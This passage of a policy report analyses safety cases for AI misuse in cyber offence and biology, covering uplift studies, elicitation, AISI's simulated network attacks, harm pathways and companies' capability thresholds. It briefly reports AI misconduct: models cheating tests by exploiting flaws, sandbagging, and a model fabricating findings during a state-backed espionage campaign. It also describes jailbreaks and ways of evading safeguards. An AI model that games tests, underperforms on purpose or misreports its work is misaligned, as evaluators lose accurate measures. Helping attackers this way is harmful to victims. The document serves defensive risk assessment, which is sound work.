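If unaided participants complete 5 per cent of the tasks and assisted ones complete 25 per cent, U is 5. The ratio is easy to understand and lets researchers compare studies that use different measures, but it can mislead on its own. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent also gives a U of 5, while a rise from 50 to 100 per cent gives only 2, although it adds far more successes for the same number of attempts. If only assisted participants succeed, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite value as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest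 scrutiny, but in a small study one lucky participant could produce that result. Threat modellers comparing pathways need the two success rates as well as the ratio.

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose unusually strict statistics. Missing a model that lets an attacker do something catastrophic is a worse error here than a false alarm, which behavioural scientists usually try hardest to avoid. They therefore want each study to be large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold gain. To provide evidence of safety, researchers would have to show that the effect falls within limits they had set in advance, because a finding of "no significant difference" would not count.

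Such studies take months, while new models appear much faster. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past studies to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. They would run a human study only as a spot check or when the prediction is worrying. This would save time as long as the benchmarks still distinguish between models. Once every new model scores close to the maximum, the predicted uplift hardly changes from one model to the next, even if the actual uplift does.

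Human studies can also miss some ways of using a model. In the design that Goemans and colleagues describe, participants use the model through a chat window. A technically skilled attacker could instead build an agent, a program that lets the model run commands and react to the results by itself, and might achieve more that way than by chatting. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend choosing test set-ups to match the pathway, which can mean running both human and automated tests.

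### Testing the model at full strength

Testers under-elicit a model when they fail to bring out an ability that it has. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On a public benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for it. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and software around it, and the model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to know when they have reached the maximum.

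Goemans and colleagues respond with a procedure for pathways with sophisticated actors. Testers improve the prompts, add tools and train the model on relevant examples, repeating this until they see no more avoidable failures and extra effort brings little gain. They also track what other teams achieve with similar models, document their work and let independent reviewers read the records. Goemans and colleagues concede that other teams may keep their best methods secret, and that a state may have a private collection of vulnerabilities that it could use to train the model. In both cases they suggest setting the threshold conservatively, so that a somewhat better score in the real world would still not be dangerous. This works for modest improvements, but a margin wide enough to cover a jump from 5 to 71 per cent would leave hardly any model below the threshold.

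They also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Their main check for it is to train the model on the tested skill. They think sandbagging is less relevant when a safety case covers only misuse.

Computing power has become a large part of elicitation. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed Gemini 30 commands per attempt, while AISI usually limits tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports gains of up to 25 per cent across seven benchmarks, with newer models gaining most.

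AISI's six longest narrow tasks would each take an expert over eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. Any failure on that task under the cap was therefore due to the token budget, which an attacker can set higher.

Barnett and Thiergart think inability arguments can still work for misuse, even though tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. A developer worried about human attackers only needs confidence that its own testers got more out of the model than any attacker on the pathway could. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, who lack money and expertise, but perhaps not states. They also considered it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 overlooked important threats or under-elicited the models.

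The same test can therefore rule out one pathway and not another. Suppose a well-equipped team fails to get useful help for the small-firm extortion from a model that runs only on the developer's servers. This is fair evidence that a novice with only an ordinary account would also fail. It is weaker evidence that an intelligence service would fail, and weaker still if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then retrain the model for as long as they like, using methods developed after the tests. A developer can repeat the tests as methods improve, but it can restrict access in response to a new result only if it has kept the weights private, because it can't withdraw them once published.

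### A simulated network attack

AISI's *The Last Ones* is a cyber range that simulates an attack on a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model has to complete 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, across four sections of a network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens.

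AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported the first complete attack, which Anthropic's Mythos Preview carried out. In May, AISI published results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) shortly before the planned release of the model's weights.

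| Model | Results published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

By August 2026, according to the updated assessment, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed the range, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts. The average number of steps completed also includes progress in incomplete attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and the first version of Mythos Preview 22. Kimi K3 averaged 17, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public would not have got the same help. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting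 the attack.

The range is easier to attack than a well-defended network. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and it doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also built in a route to the goal, which a real network may not have. The attack starts after the intruder has gained access. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, given access and instructions, but AISI can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

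Because the range has no defenders, it is a better proxy for some pathways than for others. A small firm may well have nobody watching its network, so the lack of defenders matters less there than it would at a bank or a power company. But the range covers only the middle of the small-firm extortion pathway. The criminal must also get into the firm's network beforehand, then make the threat and collect the money afterwards, and a complete attack on the range is not evidence about any of these steps.

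The cost of a run also affects who could use the model in this way. In its work on open-weight models, AISI reports that a run of 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Goemans and colleagues give their least-resourced attacker a budget of up to $1,000, which would pay for about 11 runs at the higher price. None of these three models completed the range, but if the models that do complete it cost a similar amount to run, the price of computing would not stop many criminals.

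AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring, software that detects intrusions on individual machines, and real-time responses to incidents. None of the posts AISI had listed by late October 2026 announces results from such a range.

### What a failure or a pass establishes

A model can fail a test without reaching the part that measures the relevant capability. This happened to Mythos Preview in April on *Cooling Tower*, AISI's second range, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the part that the range was built to test. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May, the newer checkpoint completed the range in three of ten attempts. A developer that had dropped its infrastructure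 pathways in April because of the failed test would have had to restore them a month later.

A model that stalls halfway through a range raises a similar problem. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then made little progress. AISI notes that one can't tell from such a result whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. The difference matters when a pathway includes a human, because a person can break a long task into parts and keep the model on course. An attacker may therefore find it easy to make up for a model's poor planning, though a novice would find it harder to make up for missing skill.

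Results are also less certain when there are few runs. A model that succeeds in 26 per cent of attempts on average would still fail ten times in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A model that fails ten times on a range could therefore still have a success rate high enough for many criminals.

When a proxy is harder than the real step, a model can fail the proxy and still be able to carry out the step, as Kimi K3's results illustrate. *ExploitBench*, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can develop working exploits for 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most severe outcome is making the target run any code the attacker chooses. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. A developer that had treated this outcome as the pass mark for attacks on company networks would have concluded that Kimi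 K3 could not carry one out. Yet Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. Breaking into a neglected network evidently does not require the ability to write the most severe kind of exploit for a program as carefully maintained as Chrome.

A pass is firmer evidence than a failure because the model has done the task. Testers still have to read the record of the run, since a model sometimes gets the answer by exploiting a fault in the test. AISI found that every model it checked for this kind of cheating had attempted it. Even when a pass is genuine, it is uncertain how far the result carries over to the real attack.

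A model can do well on isolated tasks and still often fail to complete a long sequence of them. In April, Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks but completed the 32-step range in only 30 per cent of attempts. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ, but they are consistent with small failure rates compounding over many steps. A model that had one try at each of 32 steps, and succeeded at each 96 per cent of the time, would complete the whole sequence only about 27 per cent of the time (0.96³²). A pass on an isolated task is evidence about only one step in a pathway, and some steps, such as collecting a ransom, may have no test at all.

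A developer can rule out a pathway only if the model fails, despite thorough elicitation, at a step the actor cannot manage without its help. Failure at a step the actor can already do doesn't rule out the pathway, because the actor doesn't need the model there. If the model passes, the pathway stays under consideration, but the result doesn't show that the pathway is likely or would do much damage.

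### When tests narrow the field

How much tests help in choosing a pathway depends on how many of them the model passes. If the model fails everywhere, the developer has no pathway to choose. Rodriguez and colleagues put Gemini 2.0 Flash in this position, judging that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor significantly assist a high-impact one. If the three premises about the tests hold, the developer can justify the release by the model's inability alone, without a dataset of harmful requests or an uplift model. The judgement about Gemini covers only help that makes new attacks possible. Rodriguez and colleagues also thought that the AI of the time let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, which a success rate on separate challenges doesn't measure.

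Tests are most helpful for choosing between pathways when a model passes some and fails others. Kimi K3 is close to this pattern, although the evidence is preliminary and comes from few tests. Its results make an attack on a small, poorly maintained network more plausible than one that depends on a new exploit for a modern browser. For each candidate pathway, a threat modeller could mark the steps that the actor cannot manage alone and check whether the model passed the tests for them. The small-firm extortion would stay on the list if it did. An espionage pathway that needs a new browser exploit would move down the list if the actor has no other source for one. It would not move down if the actor is a state that employs people to write exploits, because the model's failure at that step would not stop the attack.

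Clymer and colleagues use test results to guide the choice of pathway. Their approach fits this situation best because it works only if the results differ between pathways.

Test results differ little between pathways when a model passes nearly every test. In May 2026 the newer Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, even under a tight token limit, and it had completed both cyber ranges. Without the limit, success rates on the narrow tasks are so high that AISI cannot calculate how long a task would have to be before the strongest models start to fail. AISI expects that ranges without defences will stop distinguishing between the most capable models. These ranges will also stop helping threat modellers choose between pathways, since a model that passes the tests for ransomware, data theft and industrial sabotage gives them no reason to prioritise any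 one of the three.

The choice must then depend on the actors, the targets and the damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points on two pathways. On the first, 1,000 criminals each attack a small firm, and each success costs the victim $50,000. On the second, five groups each attack a hospital chain, and each success costs $20 million. The model adds $10 million of expected harm on the first pathway (1,000 × 0.2 × $50,000) and $20 million on the second (5 × 0.2 × $20 million). With only two such groups, the second pathway would add $8 million, less than the first. Capability tests don't measure how many groups there are, so that estimate has to come from police, insurers and intelligence analysts, whose evidence is often poor.

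Pathways can still differ in how well the target is defended. A pass on an undefended cyber range is good evidence about an attack on a small firm, but poor evidence about an attack on a hospital chain with its own security staff. In biology, the ranking of pathways may depend instead on which actors already have a laboratory and the practical skill to use it.

Harder tests can restore some of the differences. A model that passes on the undefended range might fail when someone is monitoring the network, so the results would again distinguish the neglected firm from the guarded one. How long this lasts depends on how fast models improve. Mythos Preview failed *Cooling Tower* in AISI's April report but completed it in the May report.

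## When the other pathways may be set aside

Once a developer has chosen a pathway, its dataset of harmful requests and its uplift model cover only that pathway, so they cannot reveal a danger on the pathways the developer dropped. Dropping those pathways therefore needs its own justification. In the safety case that Clymer and colleagues sketch, only claim C1 provides that justification.

C1 has two wordings. In the summary, the AI assistant cannot pose risks in the class under study except by helping novices attempt misuse along the chosen pathway. In the full safety case, the assistant can push risk in that class above the threshold only through the chosen pathway. Any dangerous help to a professional spy would make the summary version false, but the full version, which doesn't mention novices, would still hold as long as that help didn't take the risk over the threshold.

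The safety case also has to show that risk on the chosen pathway stays below the threshold, and it supports this with a long tree of sub-claims about the red team, the safeguards and the uplift model. For C1 it lists only one piece of evidence, expert assessment of the results of dangerous capability evaluations. The developer is hypothetical, and a real one would presumably supply more. It would need to, because test results bear on only part of the claim and do not show, for example, what a criminal does when the model refuses.

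Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list comprehensive threat modelling as a core assumption of AI evaluations, and argue that many of these core assumptions cannot currently be well justified. They want regulators to require developers to state and justify the assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. Under that standard, a developer would have to publish the experts' reasoning for C1 as well as their verdict.

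### The premises behind the claim

C1 and the argument built on it need at least five premises:

1. The developer has listed every serious pathway in the class.
2. The model adds little risk on each pathway that the developer dropped.
3. The dropped pathways are acceptable together as well as one by one.
4. Only novices gain dangerous help from the model.
5. People whom the safeguards stop on the chosen pathway do not move to a dropped one.

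The full version of C1 leaves out the fourth premise, but the rest of the safety case relies on it. Clymer and colleagues argue that the safeguard tests are cautious because members of the red team are more competent than individual novices and have at least as many resources. That comparison is little evidence of how well the safeguards would work against an intelligence service.

Goemans and colleagues note that claims in their template are either true or false, and suggest that later versions attach a probability to each. If a developer is 90 per cent confident in each of C1's five premises, and the premises are independent, it should be only about 59 per cent confident that all five are true (0.9⁵). To be 90 per cent confident in all five, it would need to be about 98 per cent confident in each.

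Failed capability tests can support the second premise, though any failed test is limited evidence. Sometimes a developer can skip the tests by calculating a ceiling on the harm a model could add. Suppose 40 groups a year attempt a certain fraud, and each success costs the victim $100,000. Even if a model turned every failure into a success, it would add at most $4 million of harm a year. A developer whose threshold is $100 million could drop this pathway without testing the model. The ceiling no longer holds if the model attracts new groups or helps groups reach richer victims. This method therefore suits pathways where something other than skill limits the number of attempts, such as the need for an accomplice inside the firm.

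### Small risks that add up

The threshold applies to the whole class of risk, so the dropped pathways count towards it. Suppose again that the threshold is $100 million of expected harm a year, and that a developer drops ten pathways because the model adds only $20 million through each. Together they add $200 million, twice the threshold, not counting the chosen pathway.

The condition that the developer has to meet is

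r_Y + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n ≤ T

where T is the threshold, r_Y is the risk the model adds on the chosen pathway after safeguards, and the other terms are the risks it adds on the dropped pathways. If the safeguards hold the chosen pathway at $60 million, the ten dropped ones have $40 million between them, or $4 million each on average.

It is unclear whether C1 applies to each pathway separately or to their total risk. If it applies to each separately, the example satisfies it, because no dropped pathway exceeds the threshold by itself, yet the model still adds more risk than the threshold allows. If it applies to the total, it rules out the example, but experts would then have to estimate the total, which they cannot get directly from test results.

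Goemans and colleagues' template has a similar gap. When they break cyber risk down into pathways, they assume in a footnote that if the risk from each pathway is acceptable, the total is too. When they combine risks across domains, such as cyber offence and biological weapons, they state the equivalent claim explicitly and expect developers to support it mainly with assessments by third parties, including governments. A developer could also state the claim explicitly for the pathways within a domain.

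Adding up the estimates can overstate the risk. A gang busy with one kind of attack has less time for another, so a sum that includes it under several pathways counts it more than once. The sum can also understate how bad a single month could get. All the pathways depend on the same model, so a universal jailbreak, which gets the model to answer almost any request, would raise the risk on all of them at once.

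How finely the developer divides the domain also affects which pathways seem small enough to drop. Ten variants of extortion at $20 million each look minor when listed separately, but a single entry of $200 million would be hard to drop. Merging similar pathways before deciding which to drop removes this distortion and takes very little work.

### Attackers who change pathways

The uplift model in Clymer and colleagues' paper assumes a fixed number of attempts a year. It also assumes that novices who face safeguards send the same requests in the same order as they would without them, but spend more time getting around refusals. In the calculation, anyone who finds this too slow gives up and causes no further harm. In practice, a criminal who can't get help with ransomware might ask the same AI model for help with another kind of theft.

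For example, suppose 1,000 criminals would each have a 20 per cent chance of extorting $50,000 from a small firm with the model's help. Safeguards deter 600 of them, preventing $6 million of expected harm. If 200 of those 600 turn to a dropped pathway, where the model gives each a 10 per cent chance of doing the same damage, $1 million of the expected harm returns. The safeguards are still well worth having, but the net harm they prevent falls to $5 million.

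Some criminals do work on several pathways at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including several by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One operator broke into organisations and also ran an online shop for stolen payment-card records. Another infiltrated and extorted two companies, and claimed to have also collected legitimate rewards from them for reporting security flaws.

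These cases are evidence that criminals are versatile, but not that a refusal moves them from one pathway to another. A developer could check its own logs for what users request after a safeguard blocks them, although it may be unable to track those who open new accounts or switch to another company's model. What a blocked user tries next depends on motive. Someone who wants money can pick any profitable crime, while someone with a grudge against one organisation will probably change methods but keep the target.

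### Conventional and novel attacks

A developer cannot prove that its list of pathways is complete. Goemans and colleagues call this uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for safety cases. In their template, developers list and test only conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and rely on monitoring after release for novel attacks.

The two categories cover every possible attack by definition, but staff watching only for unfamiliar attacks may pay little attention to a known method the developer left off its list. Goemans and colleagues want developers to justify the list by citing risk modelling from authoritative third parties or by having outsiders validate it. It would also make sense to monitor for the conventional pathways the developer considered and dropped.

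Barnett and Thiergart argue that AI might produce attacks that no list contains, because a model learns from different and far more varied material than any person does and so may be strong where people don't expect it. For example, a language model also trained on genomic data might notice biological threats that human experts miss. In their 2024 template, Goemans and colleagues considered it speculative whether AI systems would lead to novel cyberattacks, because no language model released by then had done so.

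Goemans and colleagues' argument about novel attacks requires three kinds of evidence. The developer has to show that it monitors the use of its model and the wider threat landscape, probably with help from government agencies and the groups through which companies share information about attacks. It also needs a written procedure for revising the safety case when it finds a new risk, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline quickly. The emergency procedure is useless for a model with published weights, so Goemans and colleagues think the developer of such a model may need more foresight at the start.

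They leave the two weaknesses of monitoring, slow response and the incentive not to withdraw a product, for a full safety case to remedy.

Clymer and colleagues' work gives some idea of how much speed matters, although they studied a sudden failure of safeguards and not a novel attack. They simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak appears and all safeguards stop working. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time. The delay is this long because they assume a novice needs at least two weeks, and perhaps months, to cause large-scale harm. They accept that one month would be too slow for a pathway that takes a few days, and leave such pathways as an open question.

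Some real attacks are faster still. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic found that the attackers stole an enterprise software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. These times exclude preparation, when the developer might have noticed something. Even so, monitoring after release is a weak reason for setting aside a pathway that attackers can complete within a day.

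Incentives are harder to deal with, because the first signs of a novel attack will usually be ambiguous, and a company can always ask for more evidence before it withdraws a profitable model. The company could commit in advance to restricting the model if specific findings emerge, or let an outside body decide.

### Testing a representative harm

Clymer and colleagues offer a partial solution for domains with many routes to harm, in which the developer picks a conservative "representative harm" that users can get help with more easily than the others. In cyber offence, this might be a malware task that is especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If the red team cannot get the model to help with this task, users probably cannot get its help with the other harms in the category either.

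This extends a result about safeguards from one pathway to many, and doesn't depend on the model being incapable of anything. It could therefore still support C1 when a capable model passes nearly every test and the second premise fails for most pathways. The safeguards would then keep the risk low on the dropped pathways too.

Clymer and colleagues want developers to justify the choice of task with empirical evidence or expert judgement. Developers could get empirical evidence by also giving the red team a sample of requests from the dropped pathways. If the red team needs 40 hours to get help with the representative harm, and 45, 60 and 90 hours for samples from three other pathways, the choice looks sound. If a fourth sample takes ten hours, the developer has to use that pathway instead. The pathways should also rank in the same order of difficulty for different ways of evading the safeguards,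 since a disguise that works badly for malware may work well for fraud.

Developers can invalidate the comparison by improving their safeguards. If they train their filters mainly on the representative harm, requests related to it may become the hardest to get through, and developers could no longer infer anything about the other harms from blocking those requests. To avoid this, they would have to train the filters equally thoroughly on the other harms or repeat the comparison after every update.

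The number of requests matters as well as the difficulty of each. If evading the safeguards takes two hours per request, a pathway that needs 200 answers takes the attacker 400 hours, and one that needs five takes ten. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of safety case is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm. To be a conservative choice, a representative harm therefore needs to be both easy to get help with and achievable with few answers.

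In cyber offence, a task close enough to legitimate work to be conservative may be one the developer wants to allow, because security professionals need much of the same help as criminals. If the red team quickly gets help with such a task, the developer learns only that its safeguards permit security testing, not whether they would stop ransomware. Clymer and colleagues recognise the general problem that very conservative tests can raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

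### Who gains from AI in recorded misuse

There is a reasonable case that novices gain the most from AI. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that as long as models do not significantly exceed human abilities, sophisticated actors may prefer to pursue their goals directly rather than invest in getting more out of a model. They make an exception for automation, since even a model that performs below human level could appeal to these actors if it saves enough money or allows attacks on an unprecedented scale.

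Skilled attackers have since used AI in this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a well-resourced group, which the company calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. According to the company, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

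A developer that had kept only the small-firm extortion pathway would have missed this campaign, which differed in all three parts of the pathway's definition (actor, target and vector). The campaign contradicts the premise that only novices gain, and with it the summary version of C1. Whether it contradicts the full version depends on how much harm the model added. A few successful intrusions are not enough to estimate that, and the group could presumably have carried out some of them without AI. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its claims.

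The campaign is also hard to classify as either conventional or novel. The group relied overwhelmingly on openly available security testing tools, and a list of conventional attacks would have included its individual steps. Unusually, though, one model carried out nearly all of those steps, and did so faster than any human team could. A developer who had listed every step correctly could still have underestimated the pathway by assuming human speed.

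Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, reach a similar conclusion from a larger set of cases. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to ATT&CK. All 13,873 observations fitted an ATT&CK category, but ATT&CK had no category for a model that runs a whole attack and decides what to do next. A candidate list built from ATT&CK alone would therefore leave out the behaviour that they consider distinguishes the most dangerous actors.

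Their figures also show the risk of choosing a pathway by how common it is. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used the model to develop malware, and only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to another inside a network). Yet those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The score combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. It may give extra weight to activities like lateral movement, which would explain part of the gap.

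Their data also don't support the idea that novices gain most from AI. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so more skilled actors tended to score slightly higher, but skill accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation (0.28²). This evidence is indirect because the rest of the score measures more than uplift, but it suggests that a developer can't tell from someone's skill how much they gain from AI.

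In the newer cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, both expert and inexperienced attackers seem to have gained from AI. An espionage operator whom the company links to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild malware whenever security software detected it. A politically motivated hacker and several financially motivated individuals also kept up campaigns against many victims, work that Anthropic says would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. CyberScoop's account of Anthropic's report mentions Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation to produce exploits.

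The same may be true in biology, where novices are often the main concern. According to TRT Haber's *Anthropic yapay zeka modelinin biyolojik silah geliştirmek için kötüye kullanımını engelledi*, the September report includes five cases in which people, including scientists, used the company's models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. A trained scientist may already have the laboratory and practical skill that a novice lacks, and might need only the model's knowledge. A safety case restricted to novices would leave such people out.

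All of this evidence comes from one company's observations of its own models. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Neither source can show how common a pathway is among all users, or what attackers did without being caught. The recorded cases can refute a claim that a certain kind of actor never benefits, but the absence of cases for a dropped pathway is weak evidence that the pathway is safe.

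In several incidents in 2026, AI agents being tested reached real computer systems without a malicious user directing them there. A misuse pathway does not describe these incidents, because it starts with a person who intends harm.

### What should reopen a dropped pathway

The three policies Clymer and colleagues describe for their hypothetical developer do little to keep C1 up to date after release. The developer tests capabilities and safeguards before release, keeps testing the safeguards while the model is in use, and corrects the deployment when risk approaches the threshold. The tests after release cover the chosen pathway, so they would not detect growing risk on a dropped one. A developer therefore has to decide separately what should make it reconsider a dropped pathway.

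A new model is the most obvious reason to reconsider which pathways are set aside, and the developer should repeat the tests for the dropped pathways as well as the chosen one. The first *Cooling Tower* result for Mythos Preview was out of date within a month.

A new tool can have the same effect with no change to the model, as better scaffolding did for GPT-4 Turbo. Tools also spread from skilled actors to less skilled ones. Anthropic reports that anyone can now download software that reproduces much of what GTG-1002 built around Claude. A developer that had set aside a pathway because only a state could build such a system would have to reconsider that decision.

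An incident should reopen a pathway when it contradicts the reason for dropping it. Developers can prepare for this by recording that reason, together with the evidence that would overturn it. For a developer that had kept only the small-firm extortion, part of the record might look like this:

| Dropped pathway | Reason for dropping it | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| A technical non-expert sabotages an industrial site | The model failed at the control-system stage | A new model or tool gets through that stage |
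| A state agency spies on foreign governments | The agency already employs specialists | A model does most of the work in a state group's campaign |
| An amateur defrauds firms by email | Attempts are few and losses small | Attempts or losses rise sharply |

The GTG-1002 campaign would have triggered a review of the second entry in November 2025. Some triggers are less clear. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of their study to 56 per cent in the second, and that users shifted somewhat from preparing attacks towards working inside networks. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. A gradual change like this might never trigger a review unless the developer decides beforehand how large a rise warrants one.

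When a developer reopens a pathway, it can first repeat the relevant tests, roughly estimate the harm the model now adds, and use that estimate to update the total for the whole class. If the total is still below the threshold, the developer can set the pathway aside again and record the new reason, without building a full dataset and uplift model for it.

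## How AI companies write pathways into risk thresholds

The thresholds in the earlier examples were sums of money, such as $100 million of expected harm a year, but most AI companies define theirs by what a model can do. They publish safety frameworks that list levels of dangerous capability, and they commit to stronger measures once a model reaches one. To write such a level, a company has to decide which attackers worry it most, what kind of help would matter to them, and what harm could follow. These decisions narrow a broad misuse domain towards a specific harm pathway, and the wording of the level records some of them.

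### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and pathways

In the small-firm extortion example, a capability threshold might be that the model can guide someone with no security training through a whole ransomware attack. A risk threshold might be that the model adds $100 million a year to expected losses from such attacks. The pathway is the attack, including the criminal, the steps, the victim and the loss. It doesn't specify how much capability or risk is too much, so a company still needs a threshold to decide when to act.

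A capability threshold limits how far the model can raise an attacker's chance of success. The harm the model adds also depends on the number of attempts and the loss per success, which the company has to assume when it sets the threshold. If twice as many criminals attempt extortion, the added harm doubles and may exceed the risk threshold, even though the model is no more capable.

The Frontier Model Forum describes two other kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used to train the model. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model would help bring about a specified threat scenario. Compute is the easiest to measure, but more of it doesn't always mean more risk. Risk thresholds measure what people care about, but estimates of future risk are so uncertain that companies find these thresholds hard to apply reliably. Capability thresholds are a compromise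 between compute and risk thresholds, and the Forum reports that they have become the most common kind for cyber risk. It suggests using compute to choose which models to examine, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its abilities have changed materially.

### What the published wording specifies

Amazon's cyber threshold, which the Forum quotes, is unusually specific about the actor. It concerns a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, who uses the model to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. It also sets a baseline by requiring the model's help to go beyond what public research and tools already offer, but it does not specify the size of the harm.

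Other companies leave different gaps. The table below compares seven thresholds from three companies. OpenAI's current definition of Critical cyber capability comes from its *Path to Astra* (2026), and its biological levels come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For OpenAI's High cyber level and Google DeepMind's threshold, the table uses the wording that *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quoted in January from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. The CB-1 wording comes from *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's definitions. The CB-2 wording comes from *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by the policy tracker ConductAtlas of how Anthropic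 reworded the threshold in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Threshold | Actor | Help | Harm | Tests used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High cyber | None named | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks by automating whole operations, or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities | Attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or through flaws that matter in practice | Capture-the-flag tasks and a vulnerability benchmark, both now retired |
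| OpenAI, Critical cyber | None needed beyond someone to set a goal | Develops exploits for unknown flaws, or plans and carries out a novel attack | Attacks on hardened targets, including many critical systems | Exploit benchmarks and expert-led trials |
| OpenAI, High biology | Novice | Meaningful assistance | Known severe threats | Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and practical knowledge |
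| OpenAI, Critical biology | Expert, or nobody if the model does all the engineering | Uplift in developing the threat | Highly dangerous novel threat | Four biological prediction tests |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Known weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Evaluations and comparison with earlier models |
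| Anthropic, CB-2 | None named since version 3.3 | Replaces world-leading specialists throughout development | Novel weapons | Evaluations and comparison with earlier models |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | None named | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks | Additional expected harm at severe scale | None in the wording |

The thresholds for novice use of biology come closest to describing a pathway, since they specify the actor and the type of weapon. The cyber thresholds mostly specify how well the target is defended. That focus makes some sense for a model that can attack by itself, because the user's skill then matters much less. Google DeepMind's threshold is nearly a risk threshold, despite its name. Expected harm depends on how many people attack and how much damage each successful attack does, so the company can't tell from capability tests alone whether a model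 has reached the threshold.

The small-firm extortion fits these thresholds poorly. OpenAI's High cyber level, which includes automated use of flaws that matter in practice, might cover it, but the Critical level would not, because a neglected small firm isn't a hardened target. Meta's outcome threshold for widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams describes a more similar harm. The Forum leaves open how companies should treat help that adds up across many novices, compared with help that lets one actor carry out a single huge attack.

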